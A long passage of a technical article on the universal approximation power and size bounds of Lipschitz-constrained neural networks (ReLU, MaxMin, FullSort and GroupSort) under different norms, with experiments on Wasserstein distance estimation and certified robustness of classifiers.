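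Goujon's theorem also settles the case of several outputs in the Euclidean norm, which Brau and colleagues still called unknown in October 2026. They also took the density theorem for residual networks as evidence that the residual term is sufficient for expressive power, but Goujon's theorem shows that the term isn't necessary.

### Why the maximum norm is different

Goujon points out that the proof depends on rotations. To cut off a coordinate in a new direction, the network must first turn that direction onto a coordinate axis without losing length. In the Euclidean norm, orthogonal matrices do this for every direction. In the maximum norm, the only square matrices that preserve every vector's length are those that reorder the coordinates and change some of their signs. A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, violates the maximum-norm constraint.

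The half-plane projections themselves also fail in the maximum norm. For example, the first fold for J = 4 uses the projection onto the line that rises at 22.5 degrees. If two points below this line differ by (1, 1), their projections differ by about (1.21, 0.50). The Euclidean length of the difference falls from 1.41 to 1.31, but its maximum norm rises from 1 to 1.21. The projection is not 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, so no network with the ∞-norm constraint can compute it, whatever its activation.

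A different argument for ReLU couldn't succeed under the ∞-norm constraint either, because ReLU networks with that constraint stay at least ¼ away from |x| at every depth. Sorting doesn't need rotations to represent |x|. González-Sanz and colleagues note that a network that sorts the pair (x, −x) and keeps the larger coordinate equals |x| exactly, and that its matrices satisfy the ∞-norm constraint.

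Neumayer and colleagues asked their question for every p-norm. All p-norms except the Euclidean norm have as few length-preserving matrices as the ∞-norm, so Goujon's proof doesn't extend to them. The impossibility theorem for elementwise activations applies only to the ∞-norm constraint, so neither result settles the question for p strictly between 2 and infinity.

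## How large the networks must be

A density theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists for every error ε, but it doesn't limit the network's size. For any architecture, a class of networks that can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function must be large because these functions are so varied.

### Counting 1-Lipschitz functions

Take d inputs between 0 and 1 and an error of ε = 0.1. Mark the positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on each axis, which gives a grid of 5ᵈ points. At each grid point p, add either a peak or a pit, using the function

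± max(0, 0.125 − ‖x − p‖).

Grid points are at least 0.25 apart, so the peaks and pits don't overlap, and their sum is 1-Lipschitz in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm. Any two combinations of peaks and pits differ by 0.25 at some grid point, so no network can be within 0.1 of both. Each of the 2^(5ᵈ) combinations therefore needs its own network, and specifying one of these networks takes at least 5ᵈ bits.

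With two inputs that is 25 bits, enough to tell apart about 34 million functions. With ten inputs it is 9,765,625 bits, or about 1.2 megabytes, so a network with 32-bit weights needs at least 305,000 of them. For a general ε, the number of bits grows like (1/ε)ᵈ, so halving the error multiplies it by about 4 for two inputs and about 1,000 for ten. These figures are for the functions that are hardest to approximate. A linear function needs only d weights and a constant at any accuracy.

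Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) prove in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* that if a class of 1-Lipschitz functions comes within ε of every bounded 1-Lipschitz function, it must contain a function for every combination of high and low values at some set of about (1/ε)ᵈ points.

A real-valued weight can in principle hold any number of bits, so a count in bits does not limit the number of parameters. Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2026), in *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators*, bound that number with a known theorem. It states that if a ReLU network with W parameters can label a set of points in every possible way as its weights vary, by comparing its output with a threshold, then the set has at most a constant times W² points. Approximating all 1-Lipschitz functions requires every labelling of a fine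 grid, so W must grow at least like (1/ε)^(d/2). This holds for ReLU networks with or without constraints.

Unconstrained networks can come close to this smaller exponent by packing many coefficients into the digits of a single weight. Shi and colleagues point out that the norms of such networks grow without limit as the precision increases. The layer-wise constraint rules this out, by an argument that doesn't appear in these papers. Later layers cannot amplify a rounding error, so one can round every weight to a precision of ε divided by a fixed power of the network's size. (A moderate bias can replace a very large one, which only keeps a unit always on or always off.) Each weight then holds only about log(size/ε) useful bits, so the number of weights in a constrained network must grow like (1/ε)ᵈ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

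### Reaching the floor in the maximum norm

Hong and colleagues also give a formula that needs no more samples than the count suggests. Suppose f has the value yₖ at the sample xₖ, for k = 1, …, N. Any 1-Lipschitz function with these values lies between the two envelopes

maxₖ (yₖ − ‖x − xₖ‖) and minₖ (yₖ + ‖x − xₖ‖),

and the formula takes the midpoint between them. If every input is within η of a sample, each envelope is within 2η of f, on opposite sides, so the midpoint is within η. In the maximum norm, an error of 0.1 requires one sample at the centre of each cube of side 0.2. That makes 5ᵈ samples, exactly the number of bits in the count above.

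Hong and colleagues turn the formula into a ReLU network with about N nonzero weights and a depth of about log N. Its error is of order N^(−1/d), which is the best possible rate when the weights depend continuously on the target. The whole network is 1-Lipschitz in the 1-norm and the maximum norm, but in the Euclidean norm its guaranteed Lipschitz constant is √d. Hong and colleagues don't constrain the individual layers. For example, their network computes the minimum of s and t as ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) − ReLU(t − s), and the absolute values of the three output weights add up to 3.

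Sorting networks can do the same under the ∞-norm constraint, with only three weight matrices. The method comes from Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks*, who studied FullSort, an activation that sorts a whole layer at once. They proved that three matrices are enough to approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm. Their construction starts from the fact that a piecewise linear function is a minimum of maxima of linear functions:

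1. The first matrix computes all the linear functions, group by group, and adds a different large constant to each group so that sorting doesn't mix them.
2. The second matrix picks the largest value of each group and subtracts the constants again.
3. After another sort, the third matrix picks the smallest of these values.

(One step of their density proof uses linear functions that can be too steep in the maximum norm. Using only the coordinate in which the two points differ most repairs it.)

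The midpoint formula fits this scheme well, although neither paper combines the two. In the maximum norm, yₖ + ‖x − xₖ‖ is the largest of 2d linear functions, each of which adds one coordinate of x − xₖ to yₖ or subtracts it from yₖ. The smallest of the same functions is yₖ − ‖x − xₖ‖, so the first sort gives both. The second sort finds the smallest of the N maxima and the largest of the N minima, and a final row (½, ½) averages them. For an error of 0.1, this takes 150 hidden units with two inputs and about 215 million with ten. The number of units is only about 2d times the number of bits in the count.

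Cohen and colleagues suspected, but didn't prove, that two matrices are too few. In their experiments, networks with a single sort failed to learn a function made of three planes, which a network with two sorts represents exactly. After a single sort, the network must combine the sorted values with the same weights for every input. A second sort lets it discard some values before combining the rest.

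### GroupSort with Euclidean inputs

Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, gave what they believed were the first bounds on the size of weight-constrained networks that approximate Lipschitz functions. They used the constraints that Anil and colleagues introduced for Euclidean inputs, which apply the ∞-norm constraint to every weight matrix after the first.

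With groups of two, such a network can represent any 1-Lipschitz function with m linear pieces, as long as each piece covers a convex region. It needs at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units and 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 matrices, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The unit count includes m² because the function may be a maximum of m minima, each over up to m pieces. For a function of one variable with 32 pieces, the bound is 3,103 units. If the function is also convex, it is the maximum of its pieces, and 95 units are enough. The general lower bound for 32 pieces is only 5 units, so the number actually needed could be far smaller than 3,103.

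To approximate an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function, Tanielian and colleagues divide the unit cube into n small cubes with sides of about ε/(2√d) and take one sample from each. They join the samples into simplices (triangles in the plane) and interpolate linearly. The number of simplices can grow like n^(d/2), and squaring it gives a bound on the size of order

(2√d/ε)^(d²).

For ε = 0.1 this is 640,000 for two inputs and about 10¹⁸⁰ for ten.

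The proof also doesn't check that the interpolation is 1-Lipschitz, and piecewise linear interpolation can violate that condition. The min-max formula of Neumayer and colleagues avoids this problem and gives a smaller network. With N samples, it uses N² affine functions, all of slope at most 1, and its error is at most twice the distance to the nearest sample. Cubes with sides of ε/√d therefore keep the error within ε, so the network needs on the order of (√d/ε)^(2d) units. For ε = 0.1, the formula uses about 50,000 affine functions with two inputs and 10³⁰ with ten. These counts are still far above the lower bound, but the exponent is now proportional to d instead of d².

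Larger groups reduce the depth. On an interval, Tanielian and colleagues' construction needs a depth that grows like log(1/ε) and about 1/ε² units with groups of two. With groups of size 1/ε, it needs three matrices and about 1/ε units. The midpoint formula also needs only about 1/ε units with groups of two, so the saving in units doesn't require larger groups.

### How deep a MaxMin network must be

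People usually train MaxMin networks because sorting long lists is expensive. Under the ∞-norm constraint, Zhang and colleagues proved that sorting only pairs has a cost in depth. If a MaxMin network has M matrices and M is at most log₂ d, its error on the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 is somewhere at least

½ − 2^(M−2)/d,

however wide the network is.

One can derive this bound by extending their argument for elementwise activations, which adds up how much a unit's value changes as the input goes from zero to each unit vector eᵢ. The matrices still cannot raise the largest such total, but each sort can double it because a MaxMin unit depends on two values. After M − 1 sorts the total is at most 2^(M−1), while for the maximum function it is d. So for some i, the network's output changes by at most 2^(M−1)/d when it should change by 1, and its error at zero or at eᵢ must be at least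 half of that shortfall, which is the bound.

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier experiments used at most four layers. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, such a network has an error of at least 0.49 when approximating the largest input, while always outputting ½ gives an error of 0.5. Ten rounds of sorting in pairs, keeping the larger value from each pair, would compute the maximum exactly.

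Other functions need much more depth. Zhang and colleagues considered Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to every list of d zeros and ones. They showed that if a constrained MaxMin network represents such a function, a network with the same connections can represent it with only one nonzero weight, 1 or −1, in each row of its weight matrices. This network never adds inputs together, so it is equivalent to a circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with M layers and one output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, and Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2ᵈ/d gates. The depth must therefore grow in proportion to d, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a depth of this order is enough.

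Two layers are enough with a different kind of neuron. An ℓ∞-distance neuron has no weighted sum. It computes

‖x − w‖ + b,

where the norm is the maximum norm and the vector w and the number b are trainable. By the triangle inequality, it is 1-Lipschitz for every w, so it needs no constraint. To compute a maximum, set every coordinate of w to −c and set b to −c, where c is large enough that no xᵢ is below −c. Then |xᵢ + c| = xᵢ + c, and the neuron returns

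maxᵢ (xᵢ + c) − c = maxᵢ xᵢ.

For the inputs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 with c = 1, the distances are 1.2, 1.7 and 1.4, and subtracting 1 from the largest gives 0.7.

On zeros and ones, the maximum is logical OR. With b = −1, a coordinate of −1 in w keeps the corresponding input, and a coordinate of 2 negates it. So w = (−1, 2) gives max(x₁, 1 − x₂), or "x₁ or not x₂", and w = (2, −1) gives "x₂ or not x₁". A second-layer neuron with w = (2, 2) and b = −1 negates both results and takes their maximum, which is 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. Every Boolean function is an OR of ANDs, so the same method represents all of them in two layers. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers also suffice for the k-th largest of d numbers.

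Shallow networks can still need to be large. For the parity of d variables, this method uses 2^(d−1) neurons in the first layer. There are 2^(2ᵈ) Boolean functions of d variables, so most of them take nearly 2ᵈ bits to describe in any architecture.

### The spectral norm

For plain networks under the spectral-norm constraint, Goujon's theorem bounds neither width nor depth, but we can estimate how many layers the recipe would need. For an error of ε = 0.1, two inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs of length at most 1, about 40 turns keep the loss of length below a third of the error, and a grid of 484 samples is fine enough. Each turn requires repeated rounds of 485 half-space projections, with one ReLU layer per projection. Even with one round per turn, the network would have more than 19,000 layers.

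The proof uses a compactness argument to show that the process converges, so it doesn't give the number of rounds needed. Each round averages the current point with the starting point, so the network must carry an extra copy of the starting point for each round, which makes it wider. With ten inputs, a grid of this kind has about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples. These numbers are for one construction and may be far larger than the best network needs.

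Murari and colleagues' residual networks with block constraints have a fixed width of d + 3 and compute one linear function at a time, so their depth is roughly the total number of linear functions in the formula. For the min-max formula with two inputs and ε = 0.1, such a network would be 5 units wide and about 50,000 layers deep. Because the width is fixed, the network can only reach the number of weights that the counting argument requires by adding layers.

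### Norm budgets and dense networks

Statisticians often limit the product of the layers' norms to a budget K instead of limiting each norm to 1. Shi and colleagues summarize the rates for ReLU networks. For 1-Lipschitz targets with d inputs and an error of ε, the rates of Jiao, Wang and Yang (2023), who used ∞-norms, correspond to a budget of order (1/ε)^(d+1) and a width of order (1/ε)^(d+½). With two inputs and an error of 0.1, the budget is about 1,000 if we ignore constant factors. Certificates based on this budget would be about 1,000 times too small for a target whose true constant is 1. Using a slightly different norm, Yang and Zhou later reduced the budget for networks with one hidden layer to (1/ε)^((d+1)/2), or about 32 in this example.

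With ∞-norms, the budget K must be at least of order 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Scaling the result of Huster and colleagues shows that the network's slope along any line changes by at most 2K in total, while a 1-Lipschitz zigzag with a height of a few ε changes slope about 1/ε times on the unit interval.

Shi and colleagues proved in November 2026 that a fixed budget and a fixed width are enough for sufficiently smooth targets. If the target has smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives) and s is greater than d/2 + 1, a depth of order D log D gives an error of order D^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, the condition on s requires more than six derivatives, while a general 1-Lipschitz function has s = 1. There are also fewer smooth functions, and a count like the one above gives (1/ε)^(d/s) bits for them.

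Their theorem doesn't use the layer-wise constraint. The budget is a constant that depends on d and s. They compute it with a refined norm that leaves out pairs of units that can never be active together. For x² on [0, 1], the budget is about 2.3, close to the true Lipschitz constant of 2, but the constants in the general theorem are much larger.

Rauchwerger and colleagues don't require 1-Lipschitz layers either. In their dense networks, every weight is at most a constant divided by the width, so no unit can depend on just a few others. The ∞-norm of a layer can still be a constant C above 1. They prove that any such network of fixed depth is close to one of bounded size. By the parameter count above, these networks cannot be universal once the number of inputs is large enough. The threshold in their theorem is about 18 billion inputs even for two matrices, one output and the smallest weight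 bound they allow.

The limit on bending gives the same conclusion for any number of inputs. In a network with L matrices, the slope along a line changes by at most 2Cᴸ in total, so the network can't closely approximate a sufficiently fine zigzag, however wide it is. Rauchwerger and colleagues' theorem is about networks of fixed depth, so it doesn't conflict with the universality of deep networks under the spectral-norm constraint.

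The table lists the main cases, with size bounds for functions on the unit cube.

| Norm and constraint | Activation | Outputs | Universal? | Size for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm or maximum norm, network constrained only as a whole | ReLU | One | Yes | About (1/ε)ᵈ nonzero weights, logarithmic depth (Hong and colleagues) |
| Maximum norm, ∞-norm constraint on every matrix | Any elementwise | One or several | No, for d ≥ 2 | No size is enough |
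| Maximum norm, ∞-norm constraint on every matrix | MaxMin | One or several | Yes | Depth of order d for some Boolean functions (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Maximum norm, ∞-norm constraint on every matrix | FullSort | One | Yes | Three matrices (Cohen and colleagues); about 2d(1/(2ε))ᵈ units with the midpoint formula |
| Maximum norm, no constraint needed | ℓ∞-distance neurons | One | Yes | Two layers for any Boolean function (Zhang and colleagues) |
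| Euclidean inputs, ∞-norm constraint after the first matrix | GroupSort | One | Yes | Order (√d/ε)^(2d) units with the min-max formula |
| Euclidean norm, block constraints | Residual ReLU layers | One | Yes | Width d + 3, no stated limit on depth (Murari and colleagues) |
| Euclidean norm, spectral-norm constraint on every matrix | ReLU or MaxMin | One or several | Yes | No bound on width or depth in the proof (Goujon) |

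## Experiments on functions whose best answer is known

The bounds on size apply to the best network that exists, but in practice training has to find a good network, usually one with far fewer layers than the constructions use. Measuring how close a trained network comes to the best answer requires a task whose best answer can be worked out in advance. Anil and colleagues built such tasks from the Wasserstein distance.

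### A score with a maximum of 1

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q is the smallest average distance over which one has to move the mass of P to turn it into Q. An equivalent definition, the dual formula, uses 1-Lipschitz functions:

W(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q).

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's average on one and its average on the other. Anil and colleagues chose pairs of distributions at a distance of exactly 1 and trained networks constrained to be 1-Lipschitz to maximize this difference. A network that reaches 0.7 is 0.3 below the maximum, either because it cannot express a better function or because training did not find one.

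For the absolute value, Q puts all its mass at 0, and P puts half at −1 and half at 1. All the mass has to move by 1, so the distance is 1. A network f scores

½f(1) + ½f(−1) − f(0),

which is 1 for |x| and a for a|x|. This score is half of the upward bend that limits networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU network can therefore score at most ½ with one hidden layer under the spectral-norm constraint, and at most ½ at any depth under the ∞-norm constraint.

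Anil and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units under a spectral norm constraint. The GroupSort networks learned the absolute value function, but the ReLU networks did not. The experiment shows this failure only for networks of that size.

The second target is a function on the plane. One distribution puts a third of its mass on each of the points (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the other spreads a third evenly over the circle of radius 1 around each point. The best function has a cone of slope 1 at each of the three points. The ReLU networks distorted the function's shape as training pushed them towards steeper slopes. Multiplying the output by a constant corrects a function that is too flat by the same factor everywhere, but it does not correct a distorted shape.

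### Cones in many dimensions

The third target extends the absolute value to n inputs. One distribution sits at the origin, the other covers the sphere of radius 1, and the best function is the distance from the origin, a single cone. The scores were:

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
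| Maxout | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anil and colleagues found it surprising that shallow FullSort networks did so well. A calculation that isn't in their paper suggests why. When the coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere in 128 dimensions are sorted, the resulting list is nearly the same every time. A row of weights proportional to the typical sorted list, scaled to length 1, therefore gives almost the same output at nearly all points on the sphere. One sort followed by this row scores about 0.99, but at the point (1, 0, …, 0) it returns about 0.23 instead of 1. A nearly perfect score therefore doesn't imply the small error everywhere that the universality theorems guarantee.

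A similar calculation for MaxMin shows that training can fall short even with a good activation. With 128 inputs, a network with one hidden layer can score 0.80 by adding the absolute values of all coordinates with equal weights. A second hidden layer can raise the score to about 0.93 by doing the same with the variation left over from the first. Each layer needs only 256 units. The trained MaxMin networks of depth 3 scored 0.87, so a better network of the same size existed unless their layers had fewer than 256 units.

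### The scores that depth rules out

For ReLU networks, the geometry behind Goujon's proof also gives an upper limit on the score at each depth, though the papers don't contain this argument. Let D₊ be the change in a layer's values as the input goes from 0 to x, and D₋ the change as the input goes from 0 to −x. After the first weight matrix, these two vectors point in opposite directions. The score can exceed ½ only if both are positive numbers at the output, so the angle between them must fall from 180 degrees to 0.

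Every turn costs length. ReLU is firmly non-expansive, like the proximal maps in Goujon's proof, so a turn by an angle θ shrinks a difference to at most cos θ times its length. A weight matrix with spectral norm at most 1 is a symmetric shrinking followed by a rotation or reflection. The shrinking obeys the same rule, and the rotation or reflection doesn't change the angle between the two vectors. With L hidden layers there are L activations and L matrices after the first, so each vector has 2L chances to turn. The cheapest plan turns each vector by 90 degrees in equal steps, which gives

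score ≤ cos(90°/2L)^(2L).

The same limit holds for the cones in any dimension, because every point on the sphere has an opposite point. For the absolute value, we can compare it with the slopes that Goujon's recipe reaches:

| Hidden ReLU layers | Score the recipe reaches | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

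A ReLU network with three hidden layers therefore could not have matched the GroupSort networks on the absolute value, however well it was trained. On the cones with 128 inputs, ReLU networks scored 0.51 at depth 3 and 0.60 at depth 7. If depth counts hidden layers, the formula's upper limits are 0.81 and 0.92, so limited depth accounts for at least 0.19 and 0.08 of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. It may account for much more, because the limits for deep networks with 128 inputs are probably lower than the formula gives. For one hidden layer, the best score with 128 inputs is about 0.40, while the formula gives 0.50.

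### Distances between real and generated images

Anil and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, estimating the distance between real images and images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that resemble real ones. They trained GANs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, froze the generators, and then trained separate 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the distance. Nobody knows the exact distance, but each network gives a lower bound, so a higher estimate is closer to it.

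Two methods enforced the Lipschitz constraint. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, while Björck orthonormalization iteratively pushes all of the matrix's singular values to 1. The networks had three layers of 720 units.

| Activation | MNIST, spectral | MNIST, orthonormal | CIFAR-10, spectral | CIFAR-10, orthonormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
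| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of nine | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

Every orthonormal matrix also satisfies the spectral-norm constraint, so the best network under spectral normalization is at least as good as the best orthonormal network of the same size. Yet on MNIST, ReLU scored 0.95 with spectral normalization and 1.40 with orthonormal matrices. The lower score must come from training rather than from lost expressive power. The difference is about as large as that between ReLU and MaxMin under spectral normalization. Anil and colleagues report that spectral normalization allows all singular values to be 1, but that training rarely produces such matrices. On the cones, orthonormal matrices also led to faster training and higher scores, and the advantage grew with the number of inputs.

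With orthonormal matrices, ReLU networks still give a lower estimate than MaxMin networks on MNIST, 1.40 against 2.16. Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions*, varied the depth of such networks, using a different GAN and layers of 1,024 units. ReLU's estimate rose from 0.73 at depth 3 to 0.88 at depth 5 and 0.96 at depth 7, while GroupSort's rose from 1.19 to 1.37 and 1.44. ReLU went from 61% to 67% of GroupSort's estimate, but its estimate at depth 7 was still below GroupSort's at depth 3.

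Much deeper ReLU networks came closer in another test, on mixtures of Gaussian distributions in 20 dimensions. Ducotterd and colleagues tuned the network sizes and used 30 layers for ReLU and 10 for the other activations. ReLU's estimate was 11.64, and all the others were between 13.19 and 13.25, so ReLU missed at least 12% of the distance. They thought a lack of expressivity was the most likely reason. Goujon's theorem rules out a lack of expressivity that persists at any depth, but not one at 30 layers.

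Layer-wise constraints are not the only obstacle to estimating such distances. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, built harder tests with known answers. They start from a function made of several cones,

u(x) = minₙ (‖x − aₙ‖ + bₙ),

and draw points from some distribution. They then move each point along a line on which u falls with slope 1. The moved points form the second distribution, u is a best function for the pair, and the distance is the average length of the moves. The method works in spaces as large as those of 64 × 64 colour images.

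The experiments included spectral normalization and orthonormal GroupSort networks, along with methods that put no constraint on the layers, such as penalizing gradients whose length differs from 1. None of the methods computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, although many gave a useful approximation of the gradient. Since the unconstrained methods failed too, a poor estimate does not by itself indicate that constrained layers lack expressive power.

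The same caution applies to the MNIST classifiers that Anil and colleagues allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10. The ReLU network's steepest slopes were nearer to 8. The factors by which the networks stretched changes in different input directions were spread between 4 and 8 for ReLU and concentrated between 9 and 10 for GroupSort. The ReLU network clearly stayed below the limit, but the best classifier for this task is unknown.

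### Splines and zigzags

Functions of one variable make it easier to see what went wrong. Ducotterd and colleagues fitted three of them on the interval from −1 to 1: one with slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere, one that alternates between sloping and flat pieces, and the wave sin(7πx)/(7π). They tuned the network size for each activation and trained every network 25 times. Networks with learned spline activations had the lowest errors in all the tests. They had four layers of 10 units, while the ReLU networks had ten layers of 50.

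Some of their comparisons hold expressive power fixed. They proved that under the spectral-norm constraint, four activations can represent exactly the same functions on a bounded domain:

- the absolute value,
- GroupSort,
- the Householder activation,
- parametric ReLU, which has a trainable slope between −1 and 1 on one side.

Even so, with spectral normalization, all of these except GroupSort tended to get stuck in poor solutions on the wave. How the splines were trained also mattered. An earlier method divided each spline by its steepest slope after every training step, so one steep piece flattened the whole spline. Ducotterd and colleagues clipped only the pieces that were too steep and added a trainable scale. They describe the improvement as "particularly striking", although both methods train 1-Lipschitz splines.

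Training with a penalty on bending also simplified the splines. In networks that remove noise from images, each spline had 50 linear pieces available, but the average number in use fell to between 1.07 and 1.44, with no loss of quality. Most splines therefore became straight lines, which lose no slope, and a few had bends. Each network still had at least one spline with three or more pieces.

Prach and Lampert turned their zigzag into an activation, the N-activation, by making the positions of its two kinks trainable. They proved that constrained networks with this activation and only two units per layer can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that has finitely many linear pieces. A function with k kinks needs k + 5 weight matrices.

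Prach and Lampert's MaxMin networks, with three layers of 40 units, fitted the zigzag poorly between −3 and 3 even after 1,000 passes through 1,000 training points. Absolute-value networks of the same size also failed, but the N-activation network fitted it well. A single N-activation computes this target exactly, so the test strongly favours it. They also used only one depth, so the result can't show whether the other networks needed more layers or better training.

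The N-activation was sensitive to how it was trained. Its kinks needed a learning rate one tenth that of the other weights, and in one type of network, CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 72.9% depending only on where the kinks started. With the best starting positions, the N-activation and MaxMin did about equally well on image benchmarks.

### Penalizing the product of the norms

A network can learn how to divide a fixed Lipschitz budget among its layers, instead of having each layer constrained. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the product of the spectral norms to the training loss, and adjust the penalty until the product meets the budget. They also use an activation that replaces each coordinate x with the pair (cos x, sin x). This pair moves around a circle at speed 1 as x changes, so the activation doesn't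 shrink small changes anywhere.

The MNIST experiments compared training losses for budgets between 10 and 100. At a budget of 10, the loss of a ReLU network trained with the penalty was six times that of the cosine and sine network. The ratio was about twelve at a budget of 28 and less than two at 100. At 100, the ReLU network had a lower loss than the residual layers that fold their input, which had been the best method at 10. All of these losses are tiny, and every method had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79%.

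Their other experiment provides cleaner evidence about training. An autoencoder compresses each image to a few numbers, here d of them, and then reconstructs it. The classical method, principal component analysis or PCA, does this with the best possible affine map, which is 1-Lipschitz. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders that were 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned along with the weights. For MNIST images and d = 128, the mean squared errors on the training set, in thousandths, were:

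| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| PCA | 4.29 |
| ReLU with the penalty | 6.02 |
| FullSort | 6.59 |
| MaxMin | 4.27 |
| Cosine and sine with the penalty | 3.38 |

A ReLU network of this size can reproduce PCA exactly. Its first matrix computes the 128 numbers, large biases keep every unit active, and its last matrix reconstructs the image. All the matrices have spectral norm 1. FullSort can do the same if well-separated constants keep the coordinates in a fixed order. After training, both networks still had errors at least 40% above PCA's, so training did not find a solution that they could represent. MaxMin only matched PCA, even though it preserves the gradient norm.

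The advantage of cosine and sine over MaxMin is harder to interpret because every hidden layer had only d units, while the universality theorems allow any width. Kuang and colleagues also trained each autoencoder from a single random starting point, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Telling depth from training

Goujon's theorem is consistent with all these results, because it allows networks of any depth and doesn't cover training. ReLU networks could fall short because they have too few layers, because training settles on a poor solution, or because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers.

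Gradients can shrink severely at the start of training. If about half the units in each layer are inactive, the squared length of the gradient halves at every layer. After seven layers about 9% of the length is left, and after 30 layers about 0.003%. Ordinary networks compensate with larger weights, which the constraint forbids. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the steps, so a short gradient doesn't necessarily stop training. But the slope of the network shrinks by the same factor, so a deep ReLU network starts out almost flat. In the networks from Goujon's recipe for |x|, by contrast, each layer removes only a small part of the slope.

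The experiments only partly separate these causes. Comparing spectral with orthonormal matrices, or an autoencoder with PCA, isolates a failure of training but doesn't show whether small gradients caused it. Adding layers makes a network more expressive but also harder to train, so a score that barely rises with depth could mean either that the extra layers don't help much or that training doesn't use them.

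The absolute value would be a good target for an experiment that separates all three, because for each depth we know a score that is possible and a score that is not. One would train ReLU networks with 6, 14 and 30 hidden layers in three ways, many times each:

1. Start from the weights of Goujon's recipe, which already score 0.73, 0.86 and 0.93, and continue training. The results show what each depth allows.
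2. Start from random weights. Any shortfall from the first group comes from training.
3. Start from random orthonormal matrices with biases large enough to keep every unit active. The gradient then keeps its length at first. If these networks do much better than the second group, short gradients are probably an important cause.

The third group starts out linear, so one would also have to check that its units don't simply stay active.

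One more comparison would measure the effect of constraining each layer. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) describes an algorithm that computes the exact Lipschitz constant of small networks with any piecewise linear activation, including ReLU and GroupSort. One could train unconstrained ReLU networks of the same sizes, compute each network's exact constant, and divide its output by that constant. These networks would be 1-Lipschitz as a whole, and two hidden units are enough for such a network to equal |x|. If they scored close to 1 while the first group stayed near its starting scores, the difference would be how much the layer-wise constraint lowers the score at that depth.

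## What universality implies for classification

Estimating a Wasserstein distance requires a steep score, but a classifier only has to rank the classes correctly. Dividing all its scores by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so a Lipschitz constraint affects clean accuracy and certificates very differently.

### Rescaling keeps every prediction

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that an ordinary feed-forward network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, even if nobody can compute it, so g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Since g/L predicts the same class as g for every input, it has the same clean accuracy, and the same adversarial examples fool it. The gaps between the scores shrink by a factor of L, but the certified radius doesn't change, because the formula for g's radius already divides the gap by L.

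ReLU networks can also meet the layer-wise constraint without changing any prediction. For any positive c, ReLU(ct) = cReLU(t). We can therefore divide each weight matrix by its norm and rescale the biases to match, which divides all the scores by the product of the norms and leaves their ranking unchanged. This works in every norm and does not depend on a universality theorem. Even the ∞-norm constraint, under which ReLU networks cannot approximate |x|, does not reduce clean accuracy in principle.

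Rescaling the layers can weaken the certificates. For the ten copies of the tent function, the product of the norms is 1,024 but the true Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certificates are 1,024 times smaller than they could be. Béthune and colleagues offer their argument as a reply to Huster and colleagues, who wrote that Lipschitz-based methods have representational limitations. The reply works for clean accuracy but not for robustness. On logical OR, for example, networks with the ∞-norm constraint and elementwise activations can classify every input correctly, but Zhang and colleagues proved that their certified radius is at most 1/(2d). Universality matters for classification because it removes limits of this kind on the certified radius.

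### The distance-based classifier

Let A and B be two classes of inputs that are at least 2r apart, and write d(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest point of A. Define

f(x) = ½(d(x, B) − d(x, A)),

and predict class A where f is positive and class B where it is negative. When x moves by some amount, each distance changes by at most that amount, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At a point of A, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least r. At a point of B, f is at most −r. An input from either class must therefore move by at least r before the prediction can change. If two points of different classes are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can have a larger certified radius at both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved this result for any distance, with f scaled by 1/r.

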